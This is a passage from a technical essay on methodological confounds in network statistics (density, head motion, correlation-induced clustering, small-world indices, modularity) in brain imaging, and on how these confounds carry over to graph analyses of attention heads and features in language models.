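Van Wijk and colleagues tried several other corrections, including expressing a statistic as a fraction of the range between its values for a random graph and a lattice. This scaling worked fairly well for clustering, but path length still depended heavily on the number of nodes. They concluded that no method they examined gave a fully unbiased comparison, and suggested analysing graphs both with fixed density and with density free to vary.

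### The dispute over patients and controls

Fixing the density became common in clinical research because it seemed to separate the number of connections from their arrangement. But van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017) showed in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks* that, even at a fixed density, a difference in overall connection strength can reappear as a difference in arrangement. They used scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 controls, divided each brain into 68 regions, and kept the strongest 15% of correlations.

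The patients' graphs had higher global efficiency (p = 0.028), which rises as the shortest paths get shorter, and somewhat lower clustering (p = 0.052). Researchers commonly interpret this pattern as a sign of a more random network. But the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker on average. When Van den Heuvel and colleagues removed the four patients with the weakest connectivity and the four controls with the strongest, both differences disappeared (p = 0.43 and p = 0.52). A random selection of 44 patients and 40 controls still differed in efficiency (p = 0.027), so the smaller sample does not explain why that difference disappeared.

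Their explanation is that weak correlations are less reliable. Someone with weaker connectivity needs more of them to reach 15% density, and some will be noise. Noisy edges fall roughly at random and create shortcuts across the graph, which raises efficiency and lowers clustering. The graph stays the same, however, if only connections that would have been excluded anyway are weaker.

The effect also occurs in healthy people. Among 466 of them, the 100 with the weakest connectivity had higher efficiency and lower clustering than the 100 with the strongest. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also split each person's scan of about 15 minutes into halves, and the half with weaker connectivity gave the more random-looking graph. Lasting differences in brain wiring can't explain this within-person difference. The evidence that noisy edges cause the effect is weaker. In weakly connected people, the least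 certain edges appeared in fewer other people's graphs, but the correlation was only 0.16.

Fixing the density can also distort comparisons of single regions. In *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, Hallquist and Hillary simulated 50 patients and 50 controls with 264 brain regions each. They strengthened three regions' connections in the patients and weakened three others' by an amount too small to detect in the weighted graphs. With fixed density, the weakened regions appeared to have lost many connections (average t = −6.5, where anything beyond −2 is significant). With a fixed threshold, the average was −1.75. Because fixed density holds the number of edges constant, each edge the strengthened regions gain must displace another, and connections near the cut-off are lost first.

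Adjusting statistically for density recreated the problem, with an average t of −6.6. Hallquist and Hillary therefore recommend looking for differences between regions without this adjustment, then adding it as a check. Van den Heuvel and colleagues suggest adjusting for overall connectivity when the outcome is a whole-graph statistic, but acknowledge that the correction is severe. If an illness both weakens and rearranges connections, the adjustment can remove part of the real rearrangement.

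Some group differences remain after correction for overall connectivity. In a separate dataset, people with ADHD had higher clustering than controls, and a difference remained after two kinds of correction (p = 0.035 and p = 0.022). These are modest results among many tests.

### Head motion

Slight head movements during a scan also produce false differences. According to *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012), movement weakens many correlations between distant regions and strengthens many between nearby ones, even after standard corrections. This pattern resembles a real difference in organisation. Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012) sorted people into ten groups by how much they moved, to illustrate how differences can arise between groups whose only known major difference is motion.

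The problem is worst when one group moves more than the other, as children and people with autism or ADHD tend to. Some investigators concluded that autism weakens long-distance connections when their autistic participants had only moved more, according to Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025) in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*. *The use of functional and effective connectivity techniques* raises a similar doubt about the finding that brain networks develop from local to long-range connections, since children move more than adults. Motion can also distort whole-graph statistics. It lowers modularity and can inflate the apparent effect of age on connectivity, as *Integrated Analysis and Visualization of Group Differences* notes.

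Correcting for head motion helps, but it can create other problems. *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (Ciric, Wolf and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 methods on scans of 193 young adults. Methods that removed the brain's average signal left the weakest relationship between motion and connectivity, but they exposed a difference in how motion affected near and distant connections. Deleting the affected moments of the scan reduced both problems but left less data. Deletion also removes more data from the group that moves more, and the neuroscientist Randy Buckner worried in The Transmitter's *Movement during brain scans may lead to spurious patterns* that this could introduce another bias.

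More than a decade after the first warnings about head motion in brain scans, Kay and colleagues tested 45 traits in 7,270 children, using data that had already gone through standard cleaning. Motion exaggerated the association with connectivity for 42% of the traits. Strictly removing high-motion moments reduced this to 2%, but did not reduce the number of traits whose associations motion had masked. These results concern individual connections, but whole-graph statistics are calculated from the same connections.

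Correction can also go too far, because some of what correlates with motion may be real brain activity. *Combining Prospective Acquisition CorrEction (PACE) with retrospective correction to reduce motion artifacts* reports that, in the brain area that controls movement, one relationship between motion and connectivity grew stronger after correction.

### The clinical record

Bullmore and Sporns suggested clinical uses for graph statistics. Nine years later, Hallquist and Hillary reviewed 106 clinical studies and found that 69% had tested for differences in the whole graph, often with little explanation of why the disorder should affect it. Any two studies were so unlikely to use the same regions, definition of an edge, threshold and statistic that a formal meta-analysis was virtually impossible. A clinical marker would need at least as much agreement on these choices as a meta-analysis does,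 because different hospitals would need to get comparable results from it.

A whole-graph statistic can also miss large changes. In another simulation, Hallquist and Hillary strengthened one major brain network in patients and two others in controls. Statistics for those networks separated the groups clearly, but the small-world index did not (average t = 0.36).

Later evidence casts doubt on the reliability of these statistics. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* (Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues, 2022), the density of graphs from 146 recordings of electrical brain activity typically explained about 62% of the variation in a global statistic across thresholds. This matters for comparing people because their rankings also changed with the threshold. The participation coefficient, which measures how widely a node's connections spread across groups,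 was uncorrelated between thresholds. For two ways of measuring connections, clustering at some thresholds was negatively correlated with clustering at others, so people with relatively high values at one threshold tended to have relatively low values at another.

Graphs of the brain's physical wiring have comparable problems. Researchers estimate that wiring by tracing virtual fibres through a scan, and the tracing can produce too many or too few fibres in long pathways. Yeh, Jones and colleagues report in *Mapping Structural Connectivity Using Diffusion MRI* (2020) that many common global statistics depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers correct for these errors.

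The field's defenders have reasonable replies, but these support studying brain connectivity more than they support interpreting one global number as a measure of its organisation. Van den Heuvel and Sporns, in *A cross-disorder connectome landscape of brain dysconnectivity*, describe promising progress in using network methods to find changes associated with brain disorders. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also accept in their thresholding critique that many disorders probably alter connectivity. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that a difference in overall connectivity may be an important result, and that graphs are useful for locating hubs and groups.

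Fixed density still has supporters. Hallquist and Hillary cite an empirical study in which group differences were more consistent across thresholds with fixed density than with a fixed correlation threshold. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* justifies the method as a way to make people comparable and repeats its analysis at densities from 10% to 25%. Using a range helps guard against a lucky choice of threshold, but it offers little protection against differences in overall strength, which affected the results at almost every density that van den Heuvel and colleagues tried, from 1% to 35%.

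### The same confounds in language models

Researchers can measure a transformer's activity without head motion or scanner noise, but size and density still vary for uninteresting reasons. The most obvious is prompt length, because longer prompts produce larger attribution graphs. Suppose each node has about ten incoming edges, whatever the prompt length. A graph with 200 nodes then has a density of 0.050, and one with 400 nodes has 0.025. If harder questions are longer, their graphs will look sparser even though each node has about as many inputs as in the graphs for easier questions.

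Prompt length affects correlation graphs differently, because a short prompt gives fewer tokens for estimating each correlation. If tokens were independent, two unrelated components would have a correlation stronger than 0.2, in either direction, about a third of the time over 25 tokens but less than once in ten thousand times over 400. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would therefore add many false edges to the short prompt's graph. Fixing the density instead would have the drawback that van den Heuvel and colleagues found in brains.

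The number of layers affects comparisons between models because a deeper model has more components and more error nodes, and its paths can pass through more steps. The number of active features can vary from text to text, even within one model. It also depends on how strongly the transcoder's training encouraged sparsity, so a comparison of two models with different transcoders may partly reflect that training choice.

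Pruning with the same threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes. Suppose a researcher keeps the smallest set of edges that supplies 80% of the influence on the output. If four edges supply 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the rule keeps two, but if each supplies 25%, it keeps all four. The difference in size could reflect a real difference in how concentrated the computation is, but concentration is a simpler finding than a change in topology, and researchers can measure it directly.

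The model's confidence in its output can also change the graph. If a method includes enough possible next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, a confident prediction may need one output node and an uncertain one may need ten. With more output nodes, more paths survive pruning. Since models are often less confident when they are wrong, a statistic that only tracks confidence will appear to detect errors. The output probabilities already contain that information and take much less computation to obtain.

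The closest equivalent to head motion is probably any difference between prompts that shifts many activations together, such as a different template or language, or an instruction to deceive that only some prompts contain.

### A matched comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether the graphs behind a model's wrong answers have lower clustering than the graphs behind its right answers. They should use one model and one set of transcoders, which holds the number of layers and the available features constant. They can pair each wrong answer with a right answer to a prompt that has the same template and number of tokens. Within each pair, the model should have given its two answers similar probabilities, perhaps within five percentage points, and the two graphs should have had similar numbers of active features before pruning. The researchers should choose the pairs before calculating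 clustering, so that the result cannot influence the matching.

Researchers comparing two groups of graphs should build every graph twice, once with the same pruning threshold across graphs and once with the same density, and report the number of nodes, the number of edges and the total influence for both groups. If clustering differs under only one construction, the difference may come from the construction. They should also repeat the test on a random, unmatched sample of the same size as the matched one, as in the schizophrenia study, since an effect can disappear after matching only because fewer examples remain.

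The comparison among healthy people suggests a control in which researchers take only the right answers and split them by prompt length or confidence. If clustering separates high-confidence right answers from low-confidence ones about as well as it separates right answers from wrong ones, it probably isn't detecting errors themselves. Researchers can also use Van den Heuvel and colleagues' permutation test, shuffling the labels "right" and "wrong" many times and keeping only shuffles in which the two groups differ in confidence by as much as the real groups did. The real difference in clustering should be larger than nearly all the differences in the shuffled data.

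Models of different sizes are harder to match because the number of layers and heads is part of how they differ. Checkpoints from a single training run avoid this problem because they share an architecture, although the number of active features may still change as the model learns.

Matching, like adjusting for overall connectivity in patients, can remove some of the real effect. Matching on confidence can do this if low confidence is part of how an error arises. Both comparisons are therefore worth reporting. The unmatched one shows whether clustering predicts errors, and the matched one shows whether it still does when length, size and confidence are similar. Density could itself be a useful signal of reasoning errors, in which case researchers should report a result about density and not attribute it to clustering.

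## Small-world measures

A small-world graph has high clustering and short paths, and researchers combine the two in a single index. Clustering depends on density, and it has another problem when the edges are correlations.

### Clustering, path length and efficiency

If node i has dᵢ neighbours, with eᵢ edges among them, its clustering coefficient is

cᵢ = 2eᵢ / (dᵢ(dᵢ − 1)),

and the coefficient for the whole graph, C, is the average over its nodes. In the six-node graph of two triangles joined by the edge C–D, node A has two neighbours and they share an edge, so its coefficient is 1. Node C has three neighbours, and only one of the three possible pairs has an edge, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average is 0.78.

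The path length L of this graph is 27/15 = 1.8, because the shortest distances between its 15 pairs of nodes add up to 27. If even one pair had no route between them, L would be infinite. Global efficiency avoids this by averaging inverse distances,

E = average over pairs of 1/d(i, j),

so that an unreachable pair counts as zero. Here E is 0.69. Replacing A–B and E–F with A–E and B–F cuts the clustering to 0 but shortens the average path to 1.67. In a weighted graph the researcher must also choose how to turn weights into distances, and *A Path Already Walked* lists this rule among the requirements for using efficiency in a transformer.

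High clustering and short paths can coexist because a few shortcuts go a long way. In 1998, Watts and Strogatz started with a ring lattice and moved a small share of its edges to random places. The path length fell almost to that of a random graph, while most neighbourhoods stayed intact. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, turned this pattern into a continuous index:

σ = (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand),

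where the "rand" values come from random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges. A graph counts as small-world if σ is above 1. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, Bassett and Bullmore (2016), in *Small-World Brain Networks Revisited*, give a clustering ratio of about 5.6 and a path ratio of about 1.18, which makes σ about 4.7.

Because σ is a ratio of ratios, it can hide the values it was calculated from. Bassett and Bullmore point out that it can exceed 1 even when paths are long, if clustering is high enough. Papo, Zanin and colleagues (2016), in *Beware of the Small-World Neuroscientist!*, add that a clustering ratio of 2.0 can come from a clustering of 1.0 where 0.5 was expected, which is remarkable, or from 0.02 where 0.01 was expected, which may be due to chance.

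### Why correlations produce triangles

If A correlates with B, and B with C, then A and C tend to correlate too. For strong correlations this is a mathematical necessity:

r(A, C) ≥ r(A, B) × r(B, C) − √((1 − r(A, B)²)(1 − r(B, C)²)).

If A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with B, the minimum is 0.28. Below about 0.71, a positive correlation between A and C is no longer guaranteed, but they still tend to have one. If A and C are linearly related only through B, their correlation is the product of the other two, so two correlations of 0.6 give 0.36, while an unrelated pair would have 0. A and C are therefore more likely than a typical pair to pass the threshold for an edge, and that edge completes a triangle.

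Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, showed that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random ones. Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011), in *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks*, found that the finite length of recordings made even graphs built from independent random processes appear small-world. Areshenkoff (2018), in *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks*, generated 150 signals of pure noise, smoothed them as brain researchers smooth scans, and kept the strongest 30% of correlations. With the heaviest smoothing, the graphs had more than twice as many triangles at the same density.

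Longer recordings would reduce noise, but Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, found a bias that remains even with unlimited data. They connected 100 units at random, let each unit's activity depend on its own and its neighbours' activity one step earlier, and built a graph from the resulting correlations. Both the wiring and the correlation graph had a density of about 10%, but the clustering coefficient was 0.108 for the wiring and 0.236 for the correlation graph. The correlation graph's small-world index was 2.04, although the wiring was random, because units that share a neighbour become correlated whether or not they are connected to each other.

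Stam and Reijneveld describe what they considered the first fairly direct evidence of small-world anatomy in the human brain, a graph based on correlations in the thickness of 54 cortical regions across 124 people. Its small-world index was also 2.04. The match is a coincidence, since the two graphs differ in size, but it shows that random wiring can produce an index as large as one taken as evidence of small-world anatomy.

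In Hlinka and colleagues' simulations, a null model that rewires the graph but keeps each node's degree weakened the effect without removing it. Rewiring treats edges as independent, but correlations constrain one another. Suppose two signals are connected when their correlation exceeds 0.5, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C. The correlation between A and C must then be at least 0.62, so they are connected too. Rewiring can remove the edge between A and C while keeping the other two, which no signals with those correlations could produce. The randomised graphs therefore have too few triangles to be a fair baseline.

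The bias accounts for most of the small-world index in at least one set of brain scans. In *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited*, a summary of work they published in 2017, Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues used scans of 84 volunteers to build networks with 90 regions and a density of 20%. The average index was 2.33. They fitted a linear model to the scans, and its simulated activity gave an index of 2.32. When they scrambled the model's interactions at random, the index was still 2.18, so random interactions reproduced almost nine-tenths of the excess over 1. The remaining difference was statistically significant, which leaves a small part of the index to attribute to the brain's actual arrangement. The finding held with another brain atlas but held less fully for other measures of connectivity.

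An alternative to rewiring the graph is to randomise the signals and rebuild the graph from them. *Multiplane Calcium Imaging Reveals Disrupted Development of Network Topology*, a study of zebrafish, did this 100 times for each network and matched the densities. This test is stricter than rewiring, but if the randomised signals are independent of each other, a higher score for the real network shows only that its signals are related somehow. Randomly wired units would also pass. Scrambling the interactions in a fitted model is a better test of a claim about organisation.

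Researchers can also change how they estimate the edges. In the simulations in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, ordinary correlations inflated the index for all four kinds of network tested, including those that weren't small-world. Two regularised estimates, shrinkage and the lasso, were generally more accurate. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* reports that a measure that accounts for the other nodes largely avoids the problem if the recordings are long enough.

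### The dispute over the brain

In *Is the brain really a small-world network?*, Hilgetag and Goulas (2015) noted that tracing experiments had found more than 60% of the possible connections between areas of macaque cortex. They argued that at this density, the graph's clustering and path length no longer differ from those of a matched random graph. Dividing the brain more finely gives a sparser graph. With about 10,000 synapses per neuron and some ten billion neurons, a graph of individual cells would have a density of about one in a million, but nobody has mapped a mammalian brain at that scale.

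They also doubted that the small-world label describes what matters. A small-world graph may or may not have modules, for instance. They guessed that the brain has modules within modules and is sparse overall, so that some parts are hard to reach from others. They called this a large-world network.

Papo and colleagues focused on functional networks. A few false edges can act as shortcuts and make even a regular lattice look small-world. In a very large graph, a tiny fraction of long-range connections is enough to make the network measure as small-world, so brain scans with up to 100,000 nodes would typically give that result. They also doubted that short paths mean efficient communication. The shortest routes are usually best in a computer network with routers, but signals in a brain may spread along many routes at once.

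Bassett and Bullmore replied by calculating the small-world index on the dense tracing data. It was 1.21 for the macaque, at a density of 66%, and 1.31 for the mouse, at 53%. Both are above 1, so the dense data didn't refute the small-world claim. They also objected to treating all connections as equal when the strongest is about a million times stronger than the weakest.

For weighted graphs they recommend the small-world propensity, which Muldoon and colleagues introduced in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks* partly to settle this controversy. It measures how far a graph falls short of a lattice's clustering and a random graph's path length:

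φ = 1 − √((Δ_C² + Δ_L²) / 2),

where Δ_C = (C_lattice − C) / (C_lattice − C_rand) and Δ_L = (L − L_rand) / (L_lattice − L_rand). A value above 0.4 counts as small-world. The mouse scored 0.80 and the macaque 0.57, whereas the weighted version of σ put them at 1.20 and 1.25. Both indices call both brains small-world, but they disagree about which is more so.

This defends the claim fairly well for anatomical wiring, because tracers follow physical connections and the correlation bias doesn't apply. The defence is much weaker for functional networks, because the propensity still uses ordinary random graphs as one of its reference points. Bassett and Bullmore also concede that if almost every complex system is small-world, finding that a brain is too may be nearly trivial. They reply that the interest has to come from other measures and links to biology.

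### A small-world index for attention heads

Huang and colleagues built functional graphs of attention heads, so the correlation bias could affect their results. They gave each model 400 puzzles with hidden rules from the DRE-Bench benchmark, 200 at Level 1 about attributes and 200 at Level 2 about space. For each head, they recorded the query vector, a list of numbers that helps determine where the head attends, and averaged it over the tokens of the model's answer. This produced a table for each head with one row per puzzle.

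To compare two heads, they used canonical correlation analysis. This finds the combination of one head's numbers and the combination of the other's that correlate most strongly across questions, then repeats the search for further independent combinations. The similarity of heads i and j is

S(i, j) = Σ atanh(ρ_q),

where the ρ_q are the resulting correlations. The atanh function gives strong correlations extra weight: 0.5 becomes 0.55, while 0.99 becomes 2.65. They drew edges between the most similar 25% of pairs.

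Canonical correlations are easy to inflate when each head has many numbers and there are few questions. With 200 questions, subtracting the averages leaves 199 dimensions. Two heads that each used 100 of them would share at least one, and so would show a perfect correlation even if they were unrelated.

Their index multiplies clustering by efficiency instead of dividing by path length:

SWI = (C/C_rand) × (E/E_rand),

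with degree-preserving random graphs as the null model. At a density of 0.25 the efficiency term can hardly raise the result. A quarter of pairs are one step apart and the rest are at best two, so E cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A random graph of a thousand heads practically reaches that limit unless some heads have very few edges, since any two heads have about 60 neighbours in common. A high index therefore has to come from clustering. Four completely separate groups of 256 heads, each fully connected inside, would have an index of (1/0.25) × (0.25/0.625) = 1.6. That is a high score for a graph with no route at all between its groups. Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, also scored 1.60 on Level 2, so a number like this cannot establish that paths across the model are short.

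Huang and colleagues calculated the index for seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They measured performance as the average loss per token of the correct answer, so lower is better. The results on Level 2 were as follows.

| Training step | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
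| 113,000 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The loss falls and the index rises at every step. But anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with the loss in this way, and the sizes of the changes match poorly. Between steps 65,000 and 71,000, the loss fell by 0.24, its largest drop, while the index rose by only 0.04. Over the last 30,000 steps, the index rose by 0.19 while the loss barely changed. If the index tracked reasoning ability closely, its largest increases should coincide with the largest drops in loss.

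The same order appears across six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. On Level 2, models with lower loss always have a higher index, ranging from 0.93 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.70 for Qwen3-14B. Ranking the models by number of parameters gives the same order. Only two of the models are the same size, at eight billion parameters, and their indices were 1.60 and 1.59.

Pythia-6.9B is some evidence that size is not the whole explanation. At the end of training, it had a lower index than Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which are smaller but had lower loss. However, it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the other two, so the amount of training could explain the difference. To separate these possibilities, a study would need to compare models of similar size and training that differ in reasoning ability.

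Many of these graphs aren't small-world by the usual criterion, a score above 1. Six of the seven checkpoints score below 1 on both levels, as does Llama-3.2-1B. These low scores are surprising because correlation raises clustering, and they fit badly with the general claim that attention heads have a small-world organisation. Scores above 1 are also weak evidence for that claim, because the null model preserves only the number of edges at each head. Huang and colleagues cite *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* for this procedure, a paper about how much the choice of null model matters in correlation networks. A better baseline would shuffle the questions separately for each head, recalculate every similarity and rebuild the graph at the same density. This would at least show how much clustering the method creates from unrelated heads.

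The association seems to hold for other questions, since Huang and colleagues saw the same trend with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It is less clear whether it holds at other densities. They chose 0.25 after trying several densities because it allowed consistent comparisons across model families, so the consistency of the published results partly reflects that choice. The index also varies widely between repeated runs. Averaged over three seeds, it was 0.46 ± 0.67 at step 4,000 and 1.00 ± 0.88 at step 113,000. Taken at face value, those standard deviations are larger than most of the differences between checkpoints. Each model's graph also comes from its own answers, so a weak checkpoint and a strong one are processing different text.

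### What the pruning experiment supports

Huang and colleagues went beyond correlation by pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. They divided the heads into communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's connection weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score is

1 − Σ (share of weight going to community k)²,

which is higher when the connections are spread more evenly. A head with 80% of its weight in its own community and 10% in each of two others has a core score of 0.8 and a bridge score of 0.34.

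In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had low bridge scores, compared with 37% of the rest. The researchers measured a head's importance by how strongly the loss responded to a small change in its output. High core scores were also more common among the important heads, at 49% compared with 24% of the rest. "High" meant above the median for all heads, so about half of all heads should have had high scores, but these percentages work out to only 30%. Unless many heads tied at the median, something is wrong with the core figures.

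Their pruning method, Small-World Allocation, removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers where such heads are common. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. With 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights removed, the results under two standard pruning procedures, Wanda and SparseGPT, were as follows.

| How the pruning was allocated | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
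|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| By the best rival method | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| By layer scores only | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| By head scores only | 97.6 | 40.1 |
| By both | 52.6 | 20.1 |

The full method had the best results in both columns, with the lowest perplexity for all six models at both levels of pruning. Layer-level allocation contributed more than head-level allocation. Using the head scores alone was worse than pruning uniformly, and with SparseGPT the layer scores alone gave no improvement. The gain came from combining the two, a result that a theory about which individual heads matter would not have predicted.

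The similarity graph therefore contains information that helps to decide where a model can lose weights. This result held when the researchers built the graphs from three other sets of questions. It is much weaker evidence for the small-world index, because the method never uses that index. The method also protects heads with few connections across communities and prunes the connectors more heavily, although connectors keep paths short in a small-world graph.

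Pruning with the full method also preserved the index better than the alternatives did. But a method that damages a model less may preserve both its performance and its index for that reason alone. After uniform SparseGPT pruning at 50%, Llama-3.2-3B had a higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84 versus 0.80) but a lower average accuracy on a set of other tasks (45.5% versus 57.1%), so the ranking that held for intact models no longer held.

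A more direct test would compare two pruning plans that remove equally important heads, one preserving the index and the other lowering it. It should also include a plan based on head importance alone. Huang and colleagues measured head importance but didn't use it as an alternative way to allocate pruning, so it remains unclear whether the graph adds anything to that local measurement.

### Resemblance to the cortex

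In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin make a broader comparison with the brain. They studied two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. Their networks' nodes were 16,384 features per layer from Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind released in December 2025. They ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and connected features in the same layer that tended to be active together.

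Both models showed four properties known from cortical networks, at similar values: small-world organisation, modular communities, highly connected hubs, and a mismatch between structural and functional connections. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict text makes a model's organisation more like that of the cortex.

Co-activation produces triangles even more directly than correlation does. If 50 features are active on one token, they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triangles. Keeping only frequent pairs removes some of these triangles, but the rest can reflect only a shared topic. Features active on many tokens also tend to become hubs. A suitable null model would shuffle which features are active on which tokens, while preserving how often each feature is active and how many are active on each token. The abstract mentions no null model, and without one like this, the small-world and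 hub results could follow mainly from feature frequencies.

Even a result that beat this null model would be weak evidence of a shared cause. Hlinka and colleagues' scrambled linear model came within 0.15 of the brain's small-world index, but that doesn't show it was organised like a cortex. Bassett and Bullmore point out that many different growth processes can produce small-world graphs, so a brain's graph doesn't reveal which process produced it. The comparison would be more informative if it included an untrained Gemma model and networks trained on unrelated tasks. If those had the same four properties, predicting text could not be the explanation.

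## Modularity

Modularity measures how well a graph divides into separate groups. A graph can be highly clustered without dividing this way. In a ring lattice, for example, most of a node's neighbours connect to one another, but no point on the ring is a more natural place to cut than any other. Modularity could be useful for safety because people often check a complicated machine one part at a time, and they might be able to check a model the same way if its components divided into groups.

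### Scoring a division

The usual measure is Q, which the physicist Mark Newman developed with Michelle Girvan. For a graph with L edges, Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [l_s/L − (d_s/2L)²],

with one term for each group s. Here l_s is the number of edges inside the group and d_s is the total degree of its nodes. The first part of the term is the share of all edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would fall there if someone rewired the graph at random while every node kept its degree. Q therefore has a null model built into it.

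The graph of two triangles joined by the edge C–D has seven edges. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.357.

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of 0. A graph's modularity is the highest Q that any division can reach, and here no division has a higher Q than the two triangles. If edges A–E and B–F replace A–B and E–F, the best division has a Q of only 0.12. Large graphs have too many possible divisions to check them all, so researchers use search algorithms, which is called community detection.

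With m equal groups, Q is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy say that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of modules.

The other common measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, it divides the weight of the edges leaving the group by the total degree of its nodes, then adds up the results. A low value means the groups are well separated. In the six-node graph, one edge leaves each triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of edge weight that leaves a group, here one-seventh.

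The n-cut makes no allowance for chance, so it means little until a researcher compares it with a null model. When all k groups have the same total degree, the two measures are related by

Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k,

which for the two triangles gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357 again.

### Why a high Q can mislead

Random graphs can have a high Q. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair had a 2% chance of an edge. A group of about 29 nodes picked at random contains around 8 edges. But there are so many ways to divide the graph that a search typically finds seven groups of this size with around 36 edges each. Their approximate formula for the modularity of a random graph with N nodes and a mean degree of k is

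Q ≈ (1 − 2/√N) × (2/k)^(2/3).

With a mean degree of 4, this random graph has an estimated Q of 0.54, well above the level that usually indicates modules. With a mean degree of 16, the estimate is 0.21. Sparser random graphs have higher Q, so pruning an attribution graph more heavily could raise its Q without revealing any real groups.

A ring lattice also has high modularity. By another formula from Guimerà and colleagues, a ring of 100 nodes with a mean degree of 10 has a modularity of about 0.65, because most edges fall within the arcs when the ring is divided into six. The same is true of any graph whose nodes connect mainly to nearby nodes. If influence in a transformer ran mostly between neighbouring layers, grouping consecutive layers would give a high Q whatever the model had learned. This is another reason for a null model to preserve layer order.

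Maximizing Q can also miss real groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy built a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected nodes, and joined each group to the next by a single edge. The correct division has a Q of 0.876, but merging the groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888. The graph has 330 edges and each group has a total degree of 22, so under the null model the expected number of edges between any two groups is 22²/660 = 0.73. Neighboring groups share one edge, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q.

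This resolution limit depends on the size of the whole graph. In a graph with L edges, two groups joined by only one edge can still merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges. For an attribution graph with 20,000 edges, that threshold is 100 edges, and a circuit that matters for safety could easily be smaller. Some versions of Q have an adjustable resolution, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that low settings merge small groups, high settings split large ones, and no setting avoids both errors when group sizes vary widely.

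Even if the correct division has the highest score, many others may come close. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset calculated in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) that in a graph with 20 well-separated groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. If the groups form a chain, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to divide the graph without splitting any group. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions differed even in which nodes they placed in the largest groups. Two researchers could therefore report nearly the same Q for a model and disagree about its modules.

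Good and colleagues found that the maximum Q depends strongly on a network's size, as clustering and path length do, and on its number of modules.

### Inferring groups

The network scientist Tiago Peixoto distinguishes descriptive from inferential community detection. Maximising Q is descriptive because it returns the highest-scoring division whether or not the edges give good evidence for any groups. An inferential method starts with a model of how groups could have produced the graph and uses it to infer which groups, if any, the edges support. Hastings gave an early example in *Community Detection as an Inference Problem* (2006), which looked for the most likely assignment of nodes to groups. Peixoto argues for the inferential approach because it can return the result that there are no groups, which protects against finding structure in noise.

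One inferential test is whether naming the groups shortens a complete description of the graph. Without groups, describing the six-node graph takes 16.7 bits, with 4 bits for the number of edges (16 possibilities, from 0 to 15) and 12.7 bits for which of the 6,435 arrangements of seven edges it has. With two groups, it takes 15.3 bits, with 6 bits to assign the nodes, 6.1 bits for the numbers of edges inside and between groups, and 3.2 bits for which of the nine pairs between groups has an edge. The edges inside the groups add nothing more because all the possible ones are present. The groups therefore save only 1.4 bits. In the rewired version of the graph, the same groups would lengthen the description to 22.4 bits, so they would fail the test.

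The two triangles have a Q in the range that usually indicates modules, but six nodes can provide little evidence for them, as the saving of 1.4 bits shows. The result of an inferential method also depends on the model it assumes for how the graph arose. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) explains that community detection uses only the pattern of links, so neither Q nor inferential methods can establish what a group of neurons does.

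### Clusterability in image classifiers

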